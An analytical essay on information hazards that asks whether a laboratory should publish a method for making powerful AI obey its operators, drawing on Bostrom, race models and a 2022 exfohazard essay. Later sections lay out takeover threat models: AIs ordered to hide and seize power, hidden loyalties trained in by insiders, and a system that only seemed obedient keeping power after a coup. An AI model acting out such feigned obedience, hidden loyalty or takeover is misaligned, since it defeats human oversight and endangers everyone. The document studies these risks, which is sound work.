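# Information hazards: when publishing a solution starts a race

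## What kind of information hazard this is

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011) and sorted such risks into more than thirty types. The best-known examples are recipes, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. Solutions to problems can also be hazardous. Some technologies would greatly benefit whoever mastered them first, but nobody can gain that benefit while nobody can control the technology or enforce an agreement about its use. Publishing a solution to either problem puts the benefit within every competitor's reach at once and may start a race. Most of the literature on this hazard concerns artificial intelligence (AI).

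### A method that makes a powerful system obey

Suppose a laboratory and several rivals, some of them abroad, are developing AI systems that could do research, plan campaigns and write software far better than any person. None dares to fully use such a system, because none can make it reliably follow its operator's instructions. Then a team at the laboratory finds a training method that solves this problem. The method takes forty pages to describe, a competent rival could copy it within months, and it works for any operator and any instruction. The laboratory has to decide whether to publish it.

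Publishing is attractive because a rival that has the method is less likely to lose control of its system, and a loss of control could harm everybody, including the laboratory. But the rival would also gain a very powerful system that obeys it.

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), gave the two halves of this worry separate names. The control problem is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people whom such systems empower to use them for the common good. A control method, meaning a technique that solves the control problem wholly or in part, leaves the political problem where it was and may make it more urgent. (AI researchers usually speak of an alignment technique.)

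Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, spell out the connection for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean future AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. Nobody could use an AGI to set up a dictatorship, they argue, unless the system already did what its operators wanted to some sufficient degree. An online essay, *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, makes the point more bluntly: any method that could point an AGI at universal flourishing could point it at anything else. (An "exfohazard" is information that leads to bad outcomes once a large part of society knows it.)

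Some control methods might be less versatile than the laboratory's. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment approaches that don't increase the risk of misuse are possible in principle, but that many current techniques plausibly increase it. A commenter on the exfohazard essay objected that systems that learn their goals from human-made data may be hard to point at arbitrary targets. The reply in the same thread was that even the post that introduced this hope put its chance at about 10% at best. A method that worked only for benign purposes would be easy to publish, but the laboratory's method would also work for harmful ones.

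### What holds the rivals back

While the control problem remains unsolved, fear of an accident restrains competitors that no treaty binds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models this situation using game theory. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The model sets the value of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm from an uncontrolled system, *C*, on the same scale. *C* can exceed 1, since extinction would outweigh any strategic gain. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states pause out of self-interest if *C* is high enough, and both race if it is low.

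Under some conditions, the two states face a coordination problem. Both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that if it pauses alone, the other will rush to a risky victory.

Roussel and colleagues did not model the publication of a control method, but their numbers allow a rough guess at its effect. At a 15% risk, the expected loss from racing is 0.15 × *C*. Suppose the method cuts the risk to 1.5%. The expected loss then falls tenfold while the prize stays the same, and *C* would have to be ten times as large to produce the same expected loss as before. This estimate is rough because greater safety also reduces speed in the model.

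A race here is a competition in which being first brings such a large advantage that each party is tempted to take risks to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models races between AI teams that can get ahead by skimping on precautions. In the model, enmity (*e*) measures how bad a rival's success is for a team. A team's own success is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

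Suppose a team is sure to lose to a careful rival unless it cuts corners, and sure to win if it does, but with a risk *p* of disaster. Losing is worth 1 − *e* to the team and cutting corners is worth 1 − *p*, so the team does better by cutting corners whenever *p* is smaller than its enmity *e*. With an enmity of 0.1 it will accept any risk of disaster below 10%, and with an enmity of 0.9 any risk below 90%.

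Fear does not restrain every competitor, though. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, and in several of them the people in charge dismissed safety concerns. Building AGI without regard for safety is also faster and easier than building it safely, according to the same paper. A competitor who doesn't believe in the danger is not waiting for a control method, so publishing one would give them no new reason to race and might prevent an accident. The laboratory would therefore want to know how many of its rivals are holding back, and that number could change a good deal from year to year.

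### Bostrom's definition and his two lists

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when somebody spreads, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or enable an agent to cause it. This excludes lies and mistakes, but includes cases where the harm never happens. Convergence Analysis, a group that published a guide to the concept, explains that writing a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. Where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, the group recommends the weaker label "potential information hazard", since otherwise all of biology would qualify. It also corrects the common misreading that the information always harms the person who learns it. A laboratory's rivals, for example, could benefit from learning its method.

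Whether something counts as a hazard depends on whose interests are at stake. Bostrom gives the example of a criminal in hiding. If the police learn where he is, that is a hazard for him but may be good for everyone else. The laboratory's paper would weaken the laboratory's commercial position and help any competitor that is behind. Whether the paper would be good or bad for the public depends on what the competitors do next. It would be a mistake to confuse the laboratory's commercial interest with the public's interest. When a company says it is withholding a method for the sake of humanity, it is reasonable to ask whether it is protecting its own position.

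Bostrom classifies information hazards in two ways. One list sorts them by how the information travels: as data, as an idea, through attention, through a template that others imitate, through social signals, or through vivid presentation. The other sorts them by effect into six groups, including adversarial risks, risks to social organisation and markets, and risks from development. The lists overlap by design, and a single disclosure can fit types from both. Nine of the types are relevant to the laboratory's paper.

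### The laboratory's paper, type by type

A *data hazard* comes from specific, detailed information, such as a pathogen's genome. The forty pages and any accompanying code are data in this sense. An *idea hazard* needs no such detail. Bostrom mentions the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes it more likely that someone will replicate it. Even a one-line announcement by the laboratory would therefore help rivals. Those who had half given up on controlling their systems would learn that the problem has a solution, and could justify spending money on the search. Roussel and colleagues find a related effect in their model, where confidence that superintelligence is achievable encourages states to race, while moderate doubt widens the range of conditions under which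 a pause is rational.

An *attention hazard* arises when somebody draws notice to a potent idea, even one that is already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, so a loud public debate about viral attacks shows him where to look. Similarly, many ministers and generals have had no reason to dwell on how valuable an obedient superhuman AI system would be, though it is no secret. News that such a system exists would give them a reason. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* is largely about this danger. It warns of the moment when powerful people ask "aligned to whose preferences?" and start to think of their own, and it ends with doubt about whether it should have been published.

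Concealing an idea does not reliably prevent harm, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom recalls that Peter Wright's rather dull *Spycatcher* became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A laboratory might attract similar interest if its control researchers suddenly stopped publishing.

Of the effects, the *enemy hazard* fits most plainly: an enemy or potential enemy obtains information, becomes stronger, and so becomes a greater threat. Bostrom's setting is military research, where each side gets the other's inventions through spies and leaks. He also discusses how the competitor that is ahead should manage its lead, which bears on the timing of disclosure. A *competitiveness hazard* requires no hostility, as when a job applicant loses to a rival who knew more. Which of the two the laboratory faces depends largely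 on whether those who copy its method are hostile. A friendly firm that copies it takes some of the laboratory's customers, while a hostile military programme that copies it poses a much more serious danger than lost business.

An AI system that escapes its operators belongs to a separate type on Bostrom's list, the artificial intelligence hazard, rather than under either label. In this type, the threat comes from the sophistication of the program itself. The only reason to want the laboratory's method is that it reduces this risk, but a paper describing the method can also raise several other risks on the list.

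A *commitment hazard* is the risk that information will weaken somebody's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold cannot judge when to swerve, which makes the threat to keep going believable, so an opponent who would rather lose than crash has to give way.

Ignorance can also make a promise believable. Suppose the laboratory's government and a rival government have each promised not to deploy superhuman systems. As long as neither can control such a system, each has good reason to trust the other, because deploying one would be close to suicidal. Once both have the control method, each knows that the other could benefit from breaking its promise.

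A *norm hazard* concerns social norms that depend on what people expect of one another. Honest people prosper in a society with little corruption but lose out where corruption is widespread, and true information about how others behave can tip a society from one state into the other. Restraint among AI developers would be a norm of this sort. Roussel and colleagues describe a public statement of October 2025 in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Publishing a convincing control method would go a long way towards meeting the scientific condition, and developers who had held back because they expected others to do the same would then have to reconsider.

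*Unveiling hazards* affect arrangements that work only while people do not know how they will fare. Insurance is the standard example. Bostrom also cites the philosopher John Rawls, who defined a just society as one that people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. Support for a welfare state might weaken among elites who knew that neither they nor their grandchildren would need it. Similarly, a leader and a laggard in AI might both sign an agreement to share the gains from advanced AI while nobody knows who will collect them. If the paper then shows that the method works only on systems trained with a vast amount of computing power, which two companies own, those companies no longer need the agreement as insurance against losing.

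Bostrom includes repeated games in the same category. Players who expect to meet again may cooperate for the sake of the next round. If they know which round is the last, they have reason to cheat in it, and therefore in the round before, and so on back to the first. Competitors might infer from a working control method that the last round is close.

Finally, a *development hazard* arises when progress in a field gives people new capabilities that have bad consequences even without competition. The usual example is the work of the physicists who laid the foundations for the atomic bomb. The laboratory's paper also poses this hazard, because a small group could use an obedient system to seize power even if it had no rivals.

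None of these types covers the case alone. The adversarial types assume that a competition is already under way, while Bostrom reserves the development hazard for harms that don't depend on one, such as accidents and general abuse. He calls the boundary somewhat vague and allows that one technology may pose both kinds of risk. A race that begins with a publication doesn't fit neatly on either side, because the competitors already existed but competed little until the paper made the prize attainable.

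In an ordinary enemy hazard, the danger comes from whoever receives the information. Here it also comes from the laboratory that gave the information away, which now fears that a rival will overtake it and so has a reason to skimp on precautions. A result from Armstrong and colleagues is similarly hard to classify. In their model, teams that know one another's capabilities can run a greater risk of disaster than teams that know nothing. They call this "an interesting example of an information hazard", citing Bostrom's typology for the term, but do not say which of its types it is.

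### Four things a disclosure can reveal

Because the types overlap so much, it is more useful to ask what a rival would learn. The division below is original to this report. A disclosure can reveal any of four things.

- **That a solution exists.** This is the idea hazard in its pure form. Competitors learn that the prize is attainable, and a promise to hold back loses some of its credibility.
- **How the solution works.** This is mostly data. It strengthens whoever can use it, friend or enemy, and it is the only one of the four that makes anybody's system safer.
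- **How far each competitor has got.** A rival may discover that it is nearly level, or hopelessly behind. Either discovery can lift the veil on which an agreement depended.
- **What winning is worth.** This is where the attention hazard lies. The technology may be no closer than before, but more people want it, and those who already wanted it want it more.

The laboratory's paper could reveal all four. The title shows that a solution exists, and the methods section explains it. If the results include tests on the laboratory's largest unreleased system, rivals learn how far the laboratory has got. If they include a demonstration in which the obedient system designs a new drug in an afternoon, everybody learns how valuable winning the race would be. An editor could cut those tests and the demonstration, and a reader who only wants to keep a system under control would lose little.

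A press release that boasts of a result but keeps the method secret encourages rivals to hurry without giving them any means of being careful. This makes it hard to defend using either the argument for openness or the argument for withholding. Companies have strong commercial reasons to issue such releases.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that might agree to slow down, starting from the observation that firms' internal capabilities are often private. Rivals can observe them only after a lag, when the firm deploys its system. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive. A laboratory could therefore publish its control method in full while its rivals remain unsure for a long time where it stands in the race. Whether that uncertainty would make them behave more safely is disputed.

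The closest treatment in the literature is Bostrom's paper on openness, which distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and argues that the right policy may differ from one to the next. These categories describe what a developer releases, but what rivals learn from a release is harder to confine to one category. A safety technique usually comes with evidence that it works, and that evidence reveals something about the system on which the developer tried it.

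### Why the typology cannot settle the matter

Bostrom's aim was to catalogue the ways in which true information can do harm. He expressly did not try to establish how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so counting nine types of hazard does not show that the laboratory should keep quiet. He writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, and that the dangers of ignorance are often greater. He ends with two broad attitudes and does not choose between them. Societies could become more selective about which fields of knowledge they promote, or they could stay loyal to free inquiry and accept that it does some harm.

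A few years later, Bostrom wrote that sharing methods for making AI safe "seems unambiguously good", provided that developers don't end up revealing much else along with them. Whether this supports publication by the laboratory depends almost entirely on that condition, because its method is both a safety technique and the missing part of a product that several rivals have otherwise finished.

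## The case for withholding a control method

Bostrom's support for openness about AI safety assumed that developers could share safety techniques without giving much else away. The case for withholding a control method applies when that assumption fails. Thane Ruthenis set it out most fully in 2022, in *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*. He argued that if researchers solved the control problem, humanity might escape extinction but face something worse, a "hyperexistential" risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Others have since argued that obedient AI systems would be dangerous if too many people, or too few, controlled them.

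### Why a working method could be worse than none

Ruthenis's claim that a method for aiming an AGI would work for any goal rests on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any intelligence can have almost any goal. He measures the strength of such methods by how much of somebody's wishes, in bits of information, a developer can write into a system. A perfect world is complicated, so specifying one would take many thousands of bits. Specifying a hell would take about as many, because it requires the same knowledge of what people care about, applied to the opposite goal.

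In his view, the training methods of 2022 set an AGI's goals almost at random. A system with random goals would kill everyone, but quickly and without cruelty. Suppose a full specification takes 1,000 bits and developers can set 900 of them. Chance determines the other 100, so the odds of getting a paradise are about 1 in 10³⁰, and the odds of getting a hell are just as small. Only developers who could write nearly the whole specification could build a hell, either on purpose or through a sign error, and they would also be close to being able to build a paradise.

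On this account, incompetence leads to extinction and competence leads to whatever the operator wants. The account is crude because it treats every bit as equally important and barely allows for a system that gets most human values roughly right.

The outcome then depends on the operator, and Ruthenis trusts hardly anyone with the job. He points out that less than a century ago, most supposedly progressive countries would have erased minorities that they now protect. Some religious states would think it just for billions of unbelievers to suffer forever. Even decent people today might do something monstrous to a group they despise, such as rapists or billionaires. A humanist who cared only about humans might leave out intelligent animals and AI systems. Most people have never seriously asked what the universal good would be, so they would improvise an answer, and the AGI would carry it out.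 He thinks powerful people are even worse candidates, because politics rewards ruthlessness and displays of patriotism.

### A contest for the whole future

According to Ruthenis, people can see the opportunity to choose an AGI's goal once they grasp three ideas: an AGI can serve any goal, intelligence confers enormous power, and human preferences are complicated. A minister who knows only that AI is dangerous may support regulation, but one who grasps all three ideas can see that somebody will choose the goal, and may want to be that person. Ruthenis expects governments and armies to seek supremacy for their nation or ideology. Business leaders might want an AGI that maximises their company's revenue. He doesn't trust the general public either, and he opposes any transparency policy that would make a developer cater to public opinion about the system's goals.

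A country that loses a war can recover in a generation or two, but if an AGI permanently enforced its owner's wishes, nobody could later undo them. Competitors who understood this would be racing for permanent control rather than just a weapon. Ruthenis writes that if the players know they are racing for the entire future, "humanity has already lost".

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows why it would be so dangerous to believe that the wrong winner is worse than extinction. Their scale of enmity stops at 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and this belief puts enmity above 1. At an enmity of 1.2, losing is worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while a disaster is worth 0. A team that is sure to lose otherwise would then cut corners at any level of risk, even if disaster were certain.

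Ruthenis thinks that even cooperation between the great powers could end in catastrophe. If they agreed to finish alignment research before building AGI, and succeeded, each could lock in its own values permanently. He also doubts that they would share safety research. In some models of an AI arms race, each side considers how much its safety work would help the others, but Ruthenis expects officials to classify all of it so that no enemy can use it to lock in values the officials think barbaric.

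Governments have begun to ask whose wishes an AI system serves, though about present-day systems and with less at stake. In the summer of 2025 the AI company Anthropic signed a contract that bound the Pentagon to the company's usage policy, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a blog post from early in the dispute that followed. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes" instead. Anthropic wanted guarantees that they would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. Talks failed, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

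Two courts then reached opposite results in separate cases. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and did not genuinely fear sabotage, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain risk designation by two votes to one. It reasoned that Anthropic could train its own restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system would "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority was more concerned that Claude might follow its maker's wishes over its user's than that it might escape human control.

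### Would any winner choose a hell?

One critic objected in the comments on Ruthenis's essay that hardly anyone wants the futures he fears. The critic argued that torturing people gives a ruler no advantage once he has a superintelligence at his service, and that most people wish humanity well in the abstract. Ruthenis replied that plenty of people want terrible things for groups they hate. The critic answered that even fanatics have confused wishes, since the Taliban want unbelievers punished but also want them to convert. Ruthenis did not think this confusion would protect anyone, because an obedient AGI would carry out a confused order just as its owner imagined it. His main example was a request to maintain American military supremacy in the way the person making it typically pictures it.

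That example is hard to reconcile with the claim that some victories are worse than extinction. Permanent American supremacy might be oppressive, but billions of people could still have lives worth living. To prefer extinction, one has to believe either that the winner is fairly likely to inflict vast suffering, or that such suffering would be bad enough to outweigh everything else even if it were unlikely.

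Ruthenis gives one numerical estimate, a risk of 90% or more that a plan called the long reflection would lead to an eternal dystopia. Under this plan, developers would use a weakly controlled AGI to halt unsafe AI research worldwide, and humanity would take perhaps a century to work out what it wanted before building anything stronger. He expects that during the pause drone swarms would crush rebellions, artificial cults would spread and somebody would exploit trillions of simulated people for cheap labour. He expects an AGI to make that world permanent when the ban ended. He does not derive the figure from anything, and a reader who thinks societies can recover from bad governments has little reason to accept it.

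A ruler might also change his mind. Another commenter hoped that whoever controlled the first AGI would keep it corrigible (open to correction) and grow more generous once he no longer felt threatened. Ruthenis thought the system might be corrigible only for a time, asking fewer questions as it learnt its owner's wishes, and that an owner who had condemned some group to suffer might never look at the result. The commenter took both dangers seriously but did not think them likely enough to make extinction preferable.

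The laboratory can have good reason to withhold its method even if it doesn't believe that any outcome is worse than extinction. A serious chance that the method would entrench a tyranny is a reason not to publish it, provided that rivals without the method would hold off on building AGI. If they would build an uncontrolled AGI anyway, withholding makes sense only on Ruthenis's much stronger view that the wrong winner is worse than extinction.

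### Whether a control method serves every goal

Ruthenis uses "solving the control problem" to mean gaining the power to aim a system at a chosen goal. A critic in the same thread distinguished techniques that give a system particular values from safeguards that limit the damage whatever its values are, such as confinement, penalties for large side effects, and designs that do not pursue goals at all. These safeguards might make a powerful system reasonably safe before anyone learnt to aim one at will, if they were added to a model that had picked up tolerable values from human writing. A laboratory could publish a better confinement method with less fear of empowering a tyrant, although a confined system could still design weapons for the people who question it.

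Making a system benevolent is also different from making it obedient, because an owner could not simply order a truly benevolent AGI to oppress people. But benevolence seems easy to remove from current models. Anyone with a copy of an openly released model can retrain it to follow orders instead, apparently with little loss of ability. Publishing a method for instilling good values would therefore be safest if somebody also found a way to make those values hard to remove.

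Claude's restrictions, for example, had prevented the model from performing tasks that government users requested, according to the appeals court's opinion as reported by MeriTalk. Training can therefore limit what an operator does with a system. But Anthropic chose those limits, and a ministry with the same technique could train a model to refuse help to the government's critics.

The laboratory could test how versatile its method is by trying to train small systems towards goals its researchers dislike. If the method worked just as well for those goals, the laboratory would have direct evidence for the first step of Ruthenis's argument.

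### A small group of altruists

Somebody has to choose the goal, and Ruthenis would leave the choice to a small group of philosophically educated altruists, probably from his own community of people who worry about AI risk. He disliked how this sounded and wrote that it made him feel like a supervillain building a doomsday device in his basement.

He defended the proposal by denying that power itself corrupts. He argued that the climb to power favours ruthless people and that the struggle to keep power makes them worse. A group that gained control of an AGI by solving a research problem would not have made that climb, and it would need its power only once, to write the system's goal.

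One reader replied that people evolved to believe sincerely that they would never abuse power, because this belief helps them convince others until they have power. Ruthenis answered that the members would supervise one another, but said this could fail if they disagreed about the goal and the most vicious member won. He conceded that power-seekers could take over his community as they could any other. He also mentioned a billionaire aligned with effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and time, who had recently turned out not to be "conventionally nice".

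His distinction between power and the road to it is also weak because it protects the group only while outsiders don't know what the group has. Once ambitious people find out, joining the group becomes a road to power. And a group with rivals has to defend its position, much as any government does.

Governments may not leave such a group alone either. The blogger Gruber (2026) quotes the analyst Ben Thompson, who argued that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. The comparison holds only to the extent that AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons, which is the situation Ruthenis has in mind.

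There is also a democratic objection. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* discusses Thompson's point that Americans elected their government but not Anthropic's management. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) had spent years calling for more government oversight of AI, but he opposed the Pentagon's move because he thought it set a dangerous precedent for letting government dictate how private companies operate. Voters can remove a government that misuses AI, at least until it has a system that lets it ignore them, but they can't remove a secret group of philosophers.

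Another commenter rejected the choice between rulers and wanted to prevent any single moment of total control. Ruthenis doubted that such moments were avoidable and asked how anyone would keep power-hungry people from capturing whatever process was used instead.

### Obedient systems in many hands

According to an argument from 2024, giving many operators obedient systems to keep one another in check, so that no one has total control, would probably also end in disaster, even if everyone's control method worked.

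Advocates of withholding a control method argue that the people in charge of AGI projects will probably build systems that take orders, because they prefer their own values to humanity's average and because an obedient system is easier to correct. To keep anyone else from building AGI, one of these people would have to carry out an intervention known as a "pivotal act". If progress is gradual, the first AGI could do this only by fairly ordinary means, such as hacking rival projects to sabotage them and then monitoring the world for new ones. The attempt might fail or lead to nuclear war, or the operators might not dare to make it. AGIs that can improve themselves would then spread until somebody told one to hide, gather strength and take over.

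Whoever struck first would probably win. The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others, even though all would be better off if nobody did. Here the players meet only once, so nobody can punish a betrayal in a later round. The number of players also keeps growing.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of operators matters. Suppose each operator has a 1% chance per year of launching an attack, independently of the others. With five operators, the chance of at least one attack within ten years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With fifty, it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The 1% is only an illustration, and operators who can deter one another would not act independently. But publishing a control method would add operators, so the argument is directly relevant to the laboratory's decision about whether to publish.

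A critic thought the argument contradicted itself. If the first attack wins, the first AGI could have performed a pivotal act. If a pivotal act is too hard, a later attacker could not stop new rivals from arising either. Defenders replied that a pivotal act could be possible but kill a great many people, so responsible operators might put it off until the worst of their rivals carried it out.

Another dispute was over whether defence can keep up with attack. One sceptic thought biotechnology came closest to giving attackers such a large advantage, and doubted that every other field was like it. AGIs might also make computer networks much more secure. The reply was that an attacker could get around the defences by building self-replicating factories underground or far from Earth, and developing weapons there that nobody had prepared for. This assumes that nobody would notice the factories.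 A coalition of AGIs might find them by watching everyone, but it is uncertain whether encryption could preserve any privacy under such surveillance.

Operators would also have superhuman advisers. A well-designed system should tell its owner if a winner-takes-all fight would clearly be disastrous and a cooperative alternative existed. The argument's originator came to think that humanity could survive, though not indefinitely, with a handful of such systems under a few governments, and hoped that those governments would agree on a moratorium and share the benefits. That conclusion favours keeping the number of holders small, but it does not require the laboratory to keep the method from everybody.

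### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Limiting a control method to a few people creates its own danger. Since 2025, researchers have looked more closely at how a small group might use obedient AI to take over a country. People who plan a coup normally need soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse or inform on them. AI systems that do the same work reliably would make those refusals matter less. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a dictator's AGI must first do what he wants, and a working control method would meet that condition.

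This work adds a nearer and less exotic danger to Ruthenis's case. The plotters might be the head of a government or executives of the leading laboratory, and they don't have to want anyone to suffer or have plans for the distant future. An insider could train a hidden loyalty into a system that everyone else believed served the institution.

Ruthenis considered the hopeful possibility that an engineer ordered to program a tyrant's wishes into an AGI would secretly substitute kinder ones. He answered sarcastically with the example of March 2022, when Russia's security officials and oligarchs failed to jointly remove Vladimir Putin despite the suffering he was about to cause. A commenter objected that coups are hard because they need many people who cannot see what the others are doing and who gain by informing, whereas one or two insiders might be able to change an AGI's goal by themselves.

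Ruthenis expected that about a dozen people would handle the goal at different stages and that a separate team would check it. The commenter doubted that a project under competitive pressure could maintain that much security, and guessed that a dozen or so managers and system administrators would each be able to change the goal. If that guess is right, an engineer could use this access to save the world from a tyrant, but an ambitious one could just as easily use it to steal the AGI.

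The danger of coups is a reason both to withhold the method and to publish it. Publishing it might equip a would-be dictator abroad, but withholding it leaves a decisive technology with a few people, and outsiders who don't know how the method works would find it harder to check the laboratory's systems for hidden loyalties. Even wide publication would spread power unevenly, because the operators with the most computing power would get the most out of the method.

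A coup could also bring back the danger that the method was supposed to remove. Plotters could not easily have people supervise their AI systems during the takeover, because those people might object. The plotters would have to trust the systems to seize power for them, and a system that had only seemed obedient could then keep it.

### What to tell the public, and whom to trust with the rest

Ruthenis was willing to tell politicians and the public that making AI more capable would lead to bad outcomes, without explaining in detail why. He thought this would be enough to slow development. For instance, anger over AI companies' use of artists' work might lead to fairly effective regulation without anyone wondering who would command an AGI.

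He would give the full account to selected people, such as the heads of major AI laboratories and the most prominent researchers. He reasoned that they had not risen through ruthless politics and were plausibly decent and willing to listen to philosophical arguments. His condition was that the institutions around them must not press them to build something like a revenue maximiser. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that they will face some kind of pressure.

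An "exfohazard" is information that does harm only when it spreads widely, so the word suits this policy of telling some people and not others. *publishing alignment research and exfohazards* uses the term for alignment ideas that might also help developers make AI more capable. Its author wanted a website where writers could choose who could read each post. A reader pointed out that such a site would probably not keep out a determined superpower's intelligence agency, which could then read the writers' most dangerous ideas.

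Alignment researchers also disagree about which ideas are dangerous. Under one proposed rule, anyone who learnt an idea only from a colleague who considers it hazardous must keep it secret, even if they think the worry is absurd. People who already knew the idea, or later discover it themselves, may discuss it freely. The rule makes it safer to confide in colleagues, but it depends on people being honest about where their ideas came from.

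Deliberate vagueness can damage trust. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, note that auditors, regulators, insurers and users need credible evidence about AI risks, but AI firms often control that evidence and may have incentives to conceal or distort it. They draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. A laboratory that gave a deliberately vague account would invite comparison with those industries, and if its real reasons leaked, people might stop believing its other warnings.

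The public would also lose its say on the question Ruthenis considers most important. Voters who hear only that AI is dangerous may demand slower development, but they will have no particular reason to demand the more obvious protections against a coup, such as limits on who may command an AGI or independent checks on its goals.

Secrecy about the worst outcomes might also leave too few people working to prevent them. *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, an essay in favour of open discussion, argues that complex problems need a variety of strategies and that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would not need human help to think of threats. One reader saw merit in this but also plausible counterarguments, and recommended keeping roughly the existing level of caution.

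The vague account may not even keep the idea secret. A commenter asked Ruthenis whether he thought the whole government and military would miss the logic until AGI arrived. If they were going to notice it, the commenter argued, it would be better for them to have thought about alignment before they took over the leading projects. Ruthenis replied that if progress was fast enough, they might have no time to change their minds. By September 2026 a federal appeals court had ruled on a dispute about whose restrictions an AI model should follow, so little of that idea was still secret. The laboratory's forty pages are easier to protect, because a rival can know that control matters without knowing how to achieve it.

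## The case for publishing it

An AI system that escaped its makers' control could harm people everywhere, including the makers' rivals. In Shanghai in July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who has won a Nobel Prize and the Turing Award, argued for sharing on these grounds. He said every country wants to prevent AI from taking over, and a country that found a good way to do so would be "very happy to share it with other countries" (Yicai Global, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). He thought countries might keep to themselves methods that make AI more intelligent, but should be willing to share methods that make it safer (Pandaily, *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025*, 2025).

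### What a safer rival is worth

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its provider cannot stop anyone from using. Protection from a worldwide catastrophe is an example. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) draws on experience with climate change, nuclear safety and global health to consider whether the idea helps with the challenges of advanced AI. A developer that pays for safety research gets only part of the benefit, so developers acting alone will tend to do too little of it. But once someone has found a control method, letting others use it costs very little.

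The enmity scale from the race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of when a laboratory gains by sharing with a competitor. Suppose the laboratory can already control its own system. A rival without the method has a 30% chance of winning the race and, if it wins, a 50% chance of causing a disaster. Publishing the method removes the risk of disaster but raises the rival's chance of winning to 50%. (These figures are invented.)

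With an enmity of 0.2, secrecy is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.82 to the laboratory, and publishing is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90. With an enmity of 0.9, secrecy is worth about 0.72 and publishing 0.55. The laboratory should publish if its enmity is below about 0.43. If the method didn't help the rival win, publishing would be better at any enmity below 1. Hinton has this kind of method in mind, one that adds safety but no competitive strength.

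The calculation assumes that the rival would race with or without the method. If fear of an accident was holding the rival back, the rival posed little danger before, and publishing only creates a competitor. The calculation also leaves out risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk once an activity becomes safer.

The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* uses a story to illustrate the danger of publishing too much. Dr Good and her team discover the basic principles of AI but postpone building a superintelligence until they have done the necessary safety work. They still put their findings on the internet, where Dr Amoral downloads the plans. He runs them on his supercomputer and ends the human era. On this view, when designs are open, the most careless person in the world determines how soon a superintelligence is built.

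However, Dr Good released plans for the AI itself. A control method alone would not give Dr Amoral a superintelligence. If he already had one and was merely careless, the method would make him less dangerous, provided he used it. But if he were malicious, no one should send him the method, because it would make his system obey him.

### Bostrom on different kinds of openness

Hinton divides methods into those that make AI smarter and those that make it safer. Bostrom had drawn finer distinctions in his 2017 paper on openness, where he asked what each kind of openness would do in the short and long run.

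Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness would be good in the short run. Any number of people can use the same software or idea at once, so releasing existing work spreads useful techniques at little expense. The effect over a somewhat longer period is harder to predict. Firms that have to give away their discoveries have less reason to pay for research, but open researchers duplicate less of one another's work and can avoid patent disputes. Bostrom could not tell whether a general rule favouring openness would speed up AI development, but he thought one laboratory's voluntary decision to be more open probably would, especially if it published theoretical work.

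His main worry about the long run was that openness about science and source code would make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, competitors differ mainly in their computing power and data. If a control method takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the system is working, a leader two years ahead can spend those six months, but one two months ahead would lose its place to a less careful competitor. A leader with a small lead would face the same difficulty if a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. With enough competitors close behind, at least one of them would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

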